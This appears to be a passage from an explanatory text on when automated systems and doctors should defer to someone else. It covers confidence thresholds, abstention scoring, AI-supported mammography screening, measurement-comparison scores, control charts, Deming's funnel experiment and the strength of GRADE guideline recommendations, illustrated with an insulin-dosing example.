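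Now suppose her opinion is equally likely to move the probability to 0.1 or 0.9. At 0.9 the dose stays at 40. At 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for giving 40 and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for giving 50, so the boundary regret is 2.6. This happens half the time, so asking her reduces the expected loss by 1.3, and the hospital should ask her if the loss from asking is smaller than that. The same comparison applies to an AI system that could wait for a person with the power to veto its action.

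Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using an image classifier and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions. For each of the 25 pairs of radiologist and condition, Shah and colleagues treated the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the right answer. They measured how much the radiologist's reading improved the classifier's predictions, and correlated this improvement with boundary regret under three sets of costs.

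| Costs | Threshold for acting on a possible disease | Average correlation | Strong disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | +0.48 | 11% |
| Missed disease five times worse | 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| False alarm five times worse | 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

The last column covers the tenth of images on which the classifier and the radiologist disagreed most. The radiologists and their readings were the same in every row, so the differences between rows are due to how the errors were weighted. When a false alarm counted as five times worse than a miss, the classifier's probabilities were rarely near the decision threshold of 5/6, so a radiologist could rarely change the decision. In 18 of the 25 pairs, boundary regret was zero for every image, so the −0.11 comes from only seven pairs.

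Next they assumed that the radiologists had time to review only a tenth of the images. When missed disease and false alarms were treated as equally bad, choosing images by predicted boundary regret produced 8.8 more right answers per 100 images than no review. Choosing the images nearest the threshold produced 7.4 more, choosing those where the radiologist would probably add the most information produced 4.6 more, and choosing at random produced 3.9 more. When missed disease was treated as worse, choosing images near the threshold did almost as well as using boundary regret. When false alarms were treated as worse, no method helped much. Distance from the threshold is much easier to calculate because it does not require predicting what the radiologist will say, so it seems a sensible place for a hospital to start.

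These gains are large partly because the classifier was poor. Reviewing a random half of the images raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the classifier must have been wrong on at least about 40% of the images reviewed. Radiologists also supplied the correct answers, which probably favoured the radiologist being tested. Predicted boundary regret can also be wrong if the probabilities are biased. In one set of simulations, shifting the model's log-odds by 1, which turns 50% into 73%, made the method predict a benefit from asking in about half of the cases where there was none.

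### When confidence thresholds work

A hospital might use a simpler rule, such as acting on the program's recommendation only when its confidence is above 80%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives an exact condition for when raising such a threshold never lowers accuracy among the remaining cases. For any two confidence levels, the cases between them must not be right more often than the cases at or above the higher level. This is true whenever a case with higher confidence is always at least as likely to be right as one with lower confidence, but it can also be true in other situations.

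Doku acknowledges that these conditions require little more than that confidence mean what it should. His experiments are more informative because they show when the conditions hold. In one, a program predicted people's film ratings, and its confidence depended on how many past ratings it had for the user or the film. When the users were new, withholding the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error on the rest from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points, and the error fell at every step. When the program learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, withholding the least confident tenth cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding a quarter raised it to 1.035, which was worse than withholding none.

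Doku explains that a count of past ratings reveals missing data but not changes over time. A user may have rated hundreds of films and since developed different tastes. Disagreement among five versions of the model was a better guide, and the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, apart from one small rise. The dosing program could have the same problem. The number of similar past patients is a reasonable guide to the program's reliability for a rare condition, but not after the hospital changes its meal times.

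A threshold can satisfy the conditions and still save little work. Doku also tested a program that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 types of care. Its accuracy rose from 35% with no threshold to 86% at a threshold of 0.6 and 93% at 0.8. But only 8% of the stays reached 0.6 and 3% reached 0.8, so people would have had to handle nearly all of them.

The benefit of a threshold also depends on which model's confidence it uses. In *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), small AI models chose commands in the game Doom and passed their least confident 30% of choices to a larger reasoning model. Bailo compared this with passing on a random 30%. The questions came from recorded games, and a choice counted as right if it matched a set of rules. The table shows four of the models (an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance).

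| Small model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy after passing on 30% | Gain over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | +15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | +5 |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 |

The most accurate models gained nothing from handing off their least confident choices, because their confidence barely indicated whether a choice was right. The base version of Laya reached 75%, against 69% for the reasoning model alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The clearer benefit is that Laya did about as well as the reasoning model while using that model for only 30% of the choices.

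The 15-point gain is somewhat inflated because Bailo used the same questions to pick the best model, set the share to pass on and measure the gain. When he made those choices on half the games and tested them on the other half, the gain was 13 points. It fell to 8 when he also shuffled the order of the options, which had affected some models' answers.

Laya's confidence was also less informative than its AUROC suggests. It was high in fights, where Laya did well, and low when the right choice was to leave or pick something up, where Laya did badly. Within each kind of situation, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A fixed rule that handed off the kinds of situation where Laya did badly might therefore have worked about as well.

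### Scoring that rewards abstention

Most tests give a model a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model that is unsure always does best to guess. A test can remove this incentive by telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

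q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 when it is 75% and 9 when it is 90%.

This is the cost-based threshold again, because the deduction equals c_II/c_I. With the dosing losses, an overdose is 2.5 times as bad as an underdose, so a program that recommends 50 should lose 2.5 points for each overdose. This gives t = 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, the same confidence that a recommendation of 50 needed earlier.

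The deduction can greatly change a model's score. In the easier version of Sánchez's test on financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 90% confident in every answer but got only 82.9% of them right. With t at 90%, it would have lost 0.71 points per question on average. Claude Fable 5 would have gained an average of 0.48 points on each answer it gave with at least 90% confidence. Neither model had been told about such a deduction, and a warning might have changed their answers.

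A score like this encourages a model to follow Chow's rule, which is limited because it penalizes every abstention equally. A dosing program trained this way would learn to abstain on a patient with contradictory records, even if the doctor were less likely than the program to choose the right dose.

### Whether higher stakes call for more confidence

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If they were 1,000 and 400 instead of 10 and 4, it would still be 0.29. Hill considers this a mistake. He argues that a belief needs more confidence behind it when the stakes are higher. He describes two patients who each have a two-thirds probability, on their doctor's best guess, of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all support that figure, while the other's contradict each other. A doctor who minimises expected loss has to make the same decision for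 both, but Hill thinks she could reasonably be more cautious when the tests conflict.

In Hill's theory, the doctor has a series of ranges for the probability instead of a single figure. The narrowest contains only her best estimate. Each wider range contains the narrower ones, so she can be more confident that the probability lies within it. Hill's "cautiousness coefficient" assigns a range to each decision, with wider ranges for higher stakes. Several decision rules can use these ranges. Under one, she finds each option's worst expected loss across the range and picks the option with the smallest.

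Suppose the doctor's best estimate is a 0.2 probability that the patient needs 40 units. Both losses in the table increase tenfold from one row to the next.

| Loss from overdose, underdose | Range for the probability | Worst expected loss of 50 | Worst expected loss of 40 | Choice under Hill's theory | Choice by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.4 | 0.2 only | 0.2 | 0.32 | 50 | 50 |
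| 10, 4 | 0.1 to 0.35 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 50 | 50 |
| 100, 40 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 60 | 38 | 40 | 50 |

At the highest stakes, the doctor gives 40 even though her best estimate favours 50. Her caution raises the expected loss from 20 to 32 if that estimate is accurate for patients like this one, but lowers it from 40 to 24 if the true probability is 0.4.

A defender of expected loss would reply that the doctor's best estimate should already allow for such errors. On this view, contradictory tests are a reason to order another test, since a new result could easily change the decision. If no further test is possible, they are no reason to treat the two patients differently. Hill answers that the evidence is sometimes too limited to justify a precise estimate, as with forecasts of regional climate.

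Another objection is that people without precise probabilities can be led into a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill replies that this argument assumes a person must be willing to buy and sell a bet at the same price. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. Someone might pay up to $0.1 million for a bet that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, but sell it only for $0.8 million or more. She makes no trade at prices in between, and nobody can force a sure loss on her.

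Hill's reply convincingly answers the charge of irrationality, but his theory is hard to apply. The evidence does not determine how wide the range should be for given stakes, and Hill leaves this to the decision-maker's attitude. Two doctors with the same evidence and the same losses could then be justified in giving different doses. When a hospital has good records of similar patients, even the ranges used for high stakes should be narrow. His theory will then usually lead to the same dose as minimising expected loss, so the choice between the two matters mainly for unusual patients.

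*Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill, 2015) extends the theory to asking for help. If one option is best at every probability in the range that the stakes call for, the doctor decides for herself. In the middle row of the table, the range from 0.1 to 0.35 includes the threshold of 0.29, so neither dose is best throughout. She then passes the decision on if the drawbacks of doing so are smaller than the psychological burden of deciding without enough confidence. Otherwise she goes by her best estimate and gives 50.

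This may explain why some people pay fund managers more than the managers' extra information is worth. But it is a poor guide to what the doctor should do, because it doesn't depend on whether the person she asks knows more than she does. Hill also sketches a version that adds the value of the other person's information, which is closer to learning to defer.

### One reader or two

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, used an AI system's score to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* how this changed for half of the women in the trial. The system gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read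 those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so the score never cleared a woman by itself.

Screening with the system differed from standard screening in more than the number of readers. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the system also marked suspicious areas on the images. The radiologists had instructions to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

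| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened while doing 44% fewer readings. The false-alarm rate was about the same in both groups.

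Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

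Readings fell mostly because the score let nine-tenths of examinations go without a second reader. The extra cancers found probably have more to do with the marks and the visible scores, since removing a reader should not by itself help anyone find more. A Korean study is consistent with this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that AI support raised detection by 13.8% in that study's programme, where only one radiologist reads each examination.

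The cut-off score of 10 marked the top tenth of the risk scale and was not calculated by weighing missed cancers against extra readings. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, examinations with a score of 10 included 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the cancers that screening missed therefore had scores at which the trial used one reader. Using a second reader for examinations with a score of 9 as well would have added about 5,300 readings, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the missed cancers the second reader would find.

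## How to tell an error from ordinary variation

A hospital may want to know whether something went wrong when a doctor gave ten units more than the program recommended, or when a patient's glucose ended up 20 milligrams per decilitre above its range. Doses and glucose both vary even when everyone has done their job well, so the size of either gap means little until the hospital compares it with the expected variation.

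### Dividing the gap by its uncertainty

The basic test divides the deviation by the combined uncertainty of the two values. If the values x and y have independent errors with standard deviations s and r, the ratio is

(x − y)/√(s² + r²)

To judge whether the gap between a doctor's dose and a program's dose suggests an error, we can divide it by the standard deviation expected for the gap. For doses of 50 and 40 with standard deviations of 10 and 5, the ratio is 10/√(10² + 5²) = 0.89. If neither dose is biased and the errors are independent and normally distributed, chance alone produces a gap at least this large 37% of the time, so the gap doesn't indicate an error. If both standard deviations were 2, the ratio would be 10/√8 = 3.5, and chance would produce a gap at least this large only about four times in 10,000. In that case, the doctor or the program may have used a wrong body weight,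 they may have aimed at different glucose ranges, or the standard deviations may be too small.

If the errors have correlation ρ, the denominator becomes √(s² + r² − 2ρsr). At ρ = 0.5, the two ratios rise from 0.89 to 1.15 and from 3.5 to 5. Two parties who share most of their evidence should rarely disagree by much, so a hospital that treats their errors as independent will miss some gaps that deserve attention.

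A small ratio does not prove that the doctor and the program agree. Suppose the program's doses are ten units lower than the doctor's on average. With standard deviations of 5 and 10 and independent errors, the ratio for a single patient would exceed 2 only about 14% of the time. When the estimates are very uncertain, even a large gap gives a small ratio. If both standard deviations were 20, a gap of 30 units would give a ratio of only 1.06. Averaging over more patients makes a consistent difference easier to detect. With the original standard deviations, the average gap over 100 patients has a standard deviation of about 1.1 units, so an average gap of ten units gives a ratio of 8.9. That would establish that the doctor and the program differ, but not which of them is wrong.

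### Scores for comparing laboratories

Laboratories face the same problem when their measurements of the same thing differ. In a proficiency test (PT), an organiser sends one sample to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value. *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, explains the scores in the international standard ISO 13528. Each score divides the laboratory's deviation from the assigned value by a different quantity. In the table, u is the standard deviation of a value's error, and U is the "expanded" uncertainty, usually 2u.

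| Score | Deviation divided by | Acceptable size |
|---|---|---|
| z | A standard deviation that the organiser sets | At most 2 |
| Zeta | √(u² of laboratory + u² of assigned value) | At most 2 |
| E_n | √(U² of laboratory + U² of assigned value) | Below 1 |

A z or zeta score between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a score of 3 or more is unacceptable. Zeta is another name for the basic ratio. When U is 2u, E_n is half of zeta, so their cut-offs are practically equivalent. For the doses of 40 and 50, E_n is 0.45 with the larger standard deviations and 1.8 with the smaller ones.

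Suppose the assigned glucose value of a sample is 150, with a standard deviation of 3, and two laboratories both report 180. One gives its own standard deviation as 4, so its E_n is 30/√(8² + 6²) = 3, a clear failure. The other gives 20, so its E_n is 30/√(40² + 6²) = 0.74, which passes. Eurachem notes that a bad zeta score can come from a wrong value, a wrong uncertainty or both. A laboratory can therefore also get a good score by reporting a large uncertainty. The z score prevents this because it does not use the laboratory's own figure. If the organiser sets the standard deviation at 10, both laboratories have a z score of 3 and fail.

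A hospital needs both a zeta score and a z score for its dosing program. The zeta score shows whether the program's errors are larger than its stated confidence implies, and the z score shows whether they are too large for the job.

### When a measurement surprises the program

A Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity such as glucose from imperfect readings, applies the same ratio each time a new measurement arrives. It predicts the next reading, then moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the actual reading. The more precise the reading is relative to the prediction, the further the estimate moves.

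Suppose the filter predicts a glucose of 150 with a standard deviation of 20, and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 15. The difference between prediction and reading then has a standard deviation of √(400 + 225) = 25. A reading of 165 is 15 above the prediction, or 0.6 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. A reading of 250 is 100 above, or 4 standard deviations. Without a test for errors, the filter would give that reading 400/625, or 64%, of the weight and raise its estimate to 214.

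Engineers often set the filter to discard any reading whose ratio is above about 3. This protects the estimate from a faulty sensor, but the reading may be right and the prediction wrong, for example if the patient has eaten a meal that nobody recorded. Discarding the reading would then leave the filter underestimating his glucose. Because his insulin dose depends on the estimate, a finger-prick test is better than either accepting the reading of 250 or ignoring it.

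Over a longer period, the squares of the ratios average about 1 if the filter's stated uncertainties are right, and about 4 if the real errors are twice as large as stated. A hospital can therefore detect overconfidence without knowing the patient's true glucose, because the check needs only predictions and readings.

### Tolerance limits and guard bands

Sometimes a measurement is compared with a limit. A resistor's resistance must fall within a certain range, or a patient's glucose must be at least 70 before he goes home. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106, 2012), the standard guide to such decisions, distinguishes tolerance limits, which apply to the true value, from acceptance limits, which apply to the measured value.

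The simplest rule sets the acceptance limit for the reading equal to the tolerance limit for the true value. If both are 70, a patient whose sensor reads exactly 70 would go home, although there is about a 50% chance that his glucose is lower. The hospital can reduce that chance by setting the acceptance limit higher than the tolerance limit, and the gap between them is called a guard band. If the sensor's standard deviation is 5 and the hospital requires a reading of at least 80, the guard band is two standard deviations wide. A patient who reads exactly 80 then has a 2.3% chance of really being below 70, assuming normally distributed errors and no other information about him.

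The hospital's guard band protects the patient from a wrong acceptance, but a guard band can also go on the other side of the limit to prevent a wrong accusation. In one of OIML's examples, police measure speed with a radar whose standard deviation is 2% of the reading. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

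Moving the acceptance limit reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. OIML describes a factory whose resistors must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms. Their resistances have a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 904 in every 1,000 are good and 96 are bad. The factory's meter has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.04 ohms. OIML calculates the risks for an acceptance limit of 0.18 ohms either side of 1,500 ohms, and the other rows use the same formulas.

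| Acceptance limit | Bad resistors accepted, per 1,000 made | Good resistors rejected, per 1,000 made |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.22 | 31 | 18 |
| ±0.20 (no guard band) | 19 | 37 |
| ±0.18 | 10 | 69 |
| ±0.16 | 4 | 115 |
| ±0.12 (two standard deviations) | Fewer than 1 | 248 |

The first kind of mistake is called the consumer's risk, because the loss usually falls on whoever uses the faulty item. The second is called the producer's risk, because the factory can't sell what it has rejected. In the hospital, the patient bears the consumer's risk of going home with low glucose. The hospital bears most of the producer's risk, which is a bed occupied by someone well enough to leave.

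Each further tightening of the limit rejects more good resistors for each bad one it catches. Moving the limit from 0.20 to 0.18 rejects about 3.5, from 0.18 to 0.16 about eight, and from 0.16 to 0.12 about 34. A full guard band of two standard deviations therefore makes sense only if using a bad resistor costs many times as much as scrapping a good one.

The producer's risk is also easy to misread. In OIML's second example, a factory sets its limit so that only 0.1% of the ball bearings it makes are both bad and accepted. The producer's risk is then 7.5%. The guide explains this as 75 good bearings in every 1,000 that fail inspection, but by its own formula it is 75 in every 1,000 that the factory makes. About 4.2% of the bearings are bad, so roughly two-thirds of those that fail inspection are good. A manager who relied on the guide's explanation would greatly underestimate how many good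 bearings the factory was throwing away.

### Common causes and special causes

Guard bands apply to one item at a time, but a hospital may also want to know whether a whole process, such as insulin treatment on a ward, has changed. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for this purpose at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. He distinguished common causes, the many small influences that are always present, from special causes, which are particular events that someone can find and remove. On a ward, common causes include meals, sleep and small differences in when nurses give insulin, while a spoiled batch of insulin is a special cause.

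A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the process's average and limits usually set three standard deviations above and below it. These limits must use the standard deviation of the plotted value. Suppose patients' morning glucose averages 150 with a standard deviation of 20, and the ward plots the average of four patients each day. That average has a standard deviation of 20/√4 = 10, so the limits are 120 and 180.

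If the plotted values follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them will fall outside three-sigma limits from common causes alone. The average wait for a signal is one divided by the chance of a signal on any given day, so a stable ward has a false alarm about every 370 days. Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet* uses the same rule to find how long a chart takes to detect a real change. If the ward's average glucose rises by 10, a point falls outside the limits on about 2.3% of days, so the change takes an average of 44 days to detect. Two-sigma limits would shorten that to six days, but a stable ward would then have a false alarm about every 22 days.

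NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, describes the usual false-alarm rate as purely arbitrary and says it should depend on how much risk the managers will accept. The actual rate can be well above 0.27% when the data are skewed. Suppose the ward averages 0.8 dangerous lows a week and the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. The upper three-sigma limit is 0.8 + 3√0.8 = 3.48, so four lows in a week trigger an alarm. Chance alone produces four or more in 0.9% of weeks. The lower limit is zero, so a single week without lows cannot count as a signal of improvement.

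A process may have changed even if every point is inside the control limits. NIST gives the example of 30 points, all within the limits, with the first 25 above the centre line and the last five below it. A run like that is very unlikely to be chance.

A process can stay within its control limits, which describe what it does, and still miss its tolerance limits, which describe what someone wants from it. A ward whose patients average 200 every morning, with little variation, is in control but is treating them badly. Asking the doctor on duty to explain one high morning would be pointless, because the cause is the ward's usual practice, which the hospital would have to change.

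### The funnel experiment

Treating ordinary, or common-cause, variation as an error can make results worse. W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel aimed at a target. The marbles scatter around the target even when the aim is perfect. *The Funnel Experiment* (Singer and Ben-Gal, 2007) describes four rules for moving the funnel. One rule is to leave it alone. Another is to move it after each drop to cancel the last miss, so if a marble lands three centimetres to the right, the funnel moves three centimetres to the left. This sensible-looking correction doubles the variance compared with leaving the funnel alone.

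The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let d be the funnel's distance from the correct position and e the random error of a drop, with variance σ². The marble lands at d + e. If the experimenter corrects a fraction k of the miss, the funnel's new distance is

d − k(d + e) = (1 − k)d − ke

The random error is independent of where the funnel was, so after many drops the variance V of the funnel's position settles where

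V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives V = kσ²/(2 − k)

The marble's landing point varies because of both the funnel and the new random error, so its variance is

V + σ² = 2σ²/(2 − k)

With a full correction, k is 1 and the variance is 2σ². The funnel's new position is the last random error with its sign reversed, so where each marble lands depends on two random errors instead of one. Wang and He's *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating* gives an equivalent formula for controllers that adjust semiconductor machines after each run.

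The same thing can happen with insulin. Suppose a fixed dose keeps a patient's morning glucose at 140 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and each day's reading is independent of the others. His doctor then adjusts each dose to cancel some fraction of that morning's deviation.

| Fraction corrected | Variance multiplied by | Standard deviation of glucose | Mornings outside 100 to 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
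| 0 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 21 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 23 | 8% |
| 1 | 2 | 28 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 40 | 32% |

Small corrections do little harm, but correcting for the full deviation triples the number of bad mornings. A doctor who aimed for a full correction would unknowingly correct by 1.5 times the deviation if the insulin was 50% stronger in this patient than she thought.

Another of Deming's rules is to aim the funnel at the spot where the last marble landed. Each error then carries over to the next drop, so the marbles drift from the target without limit. By the sixteenth drop, the standard deviation is four times that of a single drop. If each doctor copied the previous doctor's dose with a small error, the doses would drift away from the right one in the same way.

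### Processes that drift

The funnel result holds only for a process that does not drift. If a patient's need for insulin rises by two units a day, a doctor who dismisses the change as noise and leaves the dose alone will be giving him 20 units too little after ten days. In a drifting process, unlike a stable one, the last deviation helps predict the next. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepts Deming's result but objects that the situations it describes are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades.

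*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a factory that made a plastic resin in batches. Some material stayed in the reactor between batches, and the factory reused its solvents, so one overly thick batch tended to follow another. After allowing for measurement error, the estimated correlation between successive batches was 0.86. A process like this is a good candidate for regular correction, although the best size of correction also depends on how certain its effect is.

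A doctor can look for the same pattern in her patient's records. If high morning readings usually follow high ones, she has reason to raise the dose, but if they are as likely to follow low ones, she should leave it alone. She needs more than a few days of readings to tell which is happening, because even with 20 readings from a stable patient, the measured correlation between successive days could easily be 0.3 or 0.4, positive or negative, by chance.

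Correction can also hide a fault. If a pump is leaking, a program that raises the dose every night may keep the patient's glucose near its target while the leak gets worse. Vander Wiel and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the predictable variation and keeping a control chart on the corrected process, to catch causes that someone ought to remove. For the pump, the chart should include the dose as well as the glucose, because the leak would show up in the dose.

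### Costs and wrong targets

A large ratio shows that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it matters. If a hospital compares the program with its doctors on 1,000 patients and finds an average difference of one unit, the ratio is about 2.8, but one unit in 40 or 50 would make little difference to most patients. The doctor's ten extra units had a ratio of only 0.89, yet they could be dangerous for a patient who needs 40 and lives alone. The size of gap that justifies action depends on the losses from acting and from not acting, so OIML calls the choice of limits a business or policy decision.

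These tests also don't check whether the target itself is right. OIML treats tolerance limits as fixed constants, but acknowledges that limits for food safety or pollution may be uncertain because the consequences of a wrong decision are hard to assess. A patient's glucose range can also be wrong. If a frail man's range is too low for him, a program that keeps him within it every morning will pass every test in this section and still put him at risk of a fall. A hospital that judges doctors by how far they depart from a guideline has the same problem.

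Proficiency tests can go wrong when the organiser takes the assigned value from the participants' own results, as ISO 13528 allows. If most of the laboratories use a method that reads 10% too high, the assigned value will also be about 10% too high, and a laboratory with the right answer may fail.

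## What happens when departures from a recommendation count as faults

Hospitals, insurers and courts sometimes treat a departure from a recommendation as a fault in itself. Suppose the dosing program takes its 40 units from a guideline, and the hospital audits how often its doctors follow that guideline. A doctor who gives 50 then has to think about the audit as well as the patient. The audit may prevent good departures as well as careless ones. Which kind it prevents more often depends partly on how sure the guideline's writers were and whether they expected every patient to get the same treatment.

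### Strong and conditional recommendations

Many medical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that defines the strength of a recommendation as how confident one can be that a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, explain that a panel makes a strong recommendation if it believes that all or almost all informed people would make the recommended choice, and a weak, or conditional, recommendation if it believes that most would but a substantial number would not.

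Folate supplements in pregnancy get a strong recommendation because they are cheap, have no proven harms, and prevent serious defects of the brain and spine. Chemotherapy for early breast cancer gets a weak one because, although most women accept it, a fair number decide that a small gain in survival does not justify the side effects.

The grade of a recommendation also determines what an auditor can reasonably count as a fault. If nearly everyone would choose the same treatment, large differences between doctors probably indicate poor care, so a government or insurer can consider using a strong recommendation as a quality measure. A hospital might also ask doctors to give a written reason when they depart from one. Andrews and colleagues consider a weak recommendation unsuitable as a quality measure, unless the measure is whether doctors informed patients and helped them choose. If the 40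 units were a weak recommendation, giving 50 would not be a fault, but failing to discuss the risk of an overnight low might be.

In a companion article, also titled *GRADE guidelines*, Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) say that panels should consider the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, patients' values and, in some cases, cost. Values alone can reverse a recommendation. One panel assumed that patients would value preventing one stroke as much as avoiding three serious stomach or bowel bleeds. Suppose a drug prevents two strokes and causes three such bleeds per 100 patients. On the panel's assumption, two strokes are as bad as six bleeds, so the benefit is twice the harm, but for a patient who minds a stroke and a bleed equally, the harm is greater than the benefit.

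Better evidence would not settle that patient's choice, so a recommendation can be conditional even when the evidence is fairly good. *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk* (Brozek, Firmino and colleagues, 2022) makes two opposite conditional recommendations about a treatment that gives people with milk allergy gradually larger amounts of milk. With moderate certainty about its effects, the panel suggested the treatment for people who care more about being able to have some milk, and advised against it for people who care more about avoiding allergic reactions during treatment. The guideline's summary attributes its conditional labels to low certainty, but patients' values better explain this pair. An auditor could not judge the quality of these patients' care from the share who had the treatment.

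Some strong recommendations are also hard to audit. Gregson, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) want hospitals to audit how they carry out the *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis*, but add that its recommendations do not replace clinical judgement. An auditor can easily check the strong recommendation that specialists report bone scans within three weeks. Another strong recommendation is that doctors use clinical judgement when a patient has risks that FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, cannot take into account. A doctor who follows that advice will sometimes depart from the calculator's result, so an audit that counted such departures as faults would penalise her for following the guideline.

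### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy after the menopause greatly reduced heart disease, and equally weak evidence suggested that it raised the risk of breast cancer. Andrews and colleagues recount that panels issued recommendations that were strong, or that doctors took as strong, and that many doctors enthusiastically encouraged their patients to take hormones. Randomised trials later found that the therapy did not protect against heart disease, at least in women well past the menopause, and that it did raise the risk of breast cancer. A hospital that had counted every decision not to prescribe hormones as a fault would have penalised the more cautious doctors.

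GRADE therefore discourages strong recommendations when certainty is low, but Andrews and colleagues allow five exceptions.

| Evidence | Example of a strong recommendation |
|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit when the patient's life is in danger | Give plasma or vitamin K to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull |
| Weak evidence of benefit, good evidence of harm or very high cost | Do not screen for cancer with head-to-toe scans |
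| Weak evidence that two treatments work equally well, good evidence that one is less harmful | Treat an early stomach lymphoma by clearing a bacterial infection before trying radiation or surgery |
| Good evidence that two treatments work equally well, weak evidence that one is more harmful | Avoid certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy |
| Good evidence of a modest benefit, weak evidence of catastrophic harm | Do not give testosterone to men with prostate cancer |

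In each case, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence showed that it was wrong. The reasoning is the same as when weighing one mistake against another. If failing to give a life-saving drug has a loss of 100 and giving a useless one has a loss of 5, the drug is worth giving when its chance of saving the patient is above 5/105, or about 5%, which weak evidence can easily establish.

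The dispute is over when low-certainty evidence can justify a strong recommendation. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, say that recommendations based on such evidence should be conditional in all but special circumstances. A Brazilian anaesthesia guideline, *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, lists broader grounds for a strong recommendation, including clear benefit, minimal risk and low cost. Including clear benefit is puzzling, because the benefit is not clear if the evidence has low certainty. Minimal risk and low cost are better grounds, but they are stronger reasons to try a treatment than to penalise a doctor who doesn't.

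A strong recommendation based on weak evidence can therefore be good advice but a bad choice for a quality measure. The advice to give plasma or vitamin K is right for almost every patient with bleeding inside the skull, given what doctors know now. But a new trial is more likely to overturn that advice than the advice on folate, and a quality measure may stay in use for years after the evidence has changed.

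### When a patient stays above target

Many people with high blood pressure or diabetes stay above their target for months or years while their treatment stays the same. In 2001 Phillips and colleagues named this clinical inertia, and later writers also call it therapeutic inertia. *The concept and definition of therapeutic inertia in hypertension in primary care* (Lebeau, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2014) quotes the 2001 definition, "recognition of the problem, but failure to act". The term applies when the target is clear, reaching it has well-established benefits, effective treatment is widely available, and the doctor does not start or intensify that treatment "appropriately".

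A 2006 definition by Okonofua and colleagues covers any failure to start a drug or raise a dose after an abnormal result. Lebeau and colleagues treat it as the same as the definition by Phillips and colleagues, but it leaves out the word "appropriately", which makes it a fault to leave treatment unchanged after any high reading. Phillips and colleagues had warned that applying guidelines uniformly could lead to overtreatment.

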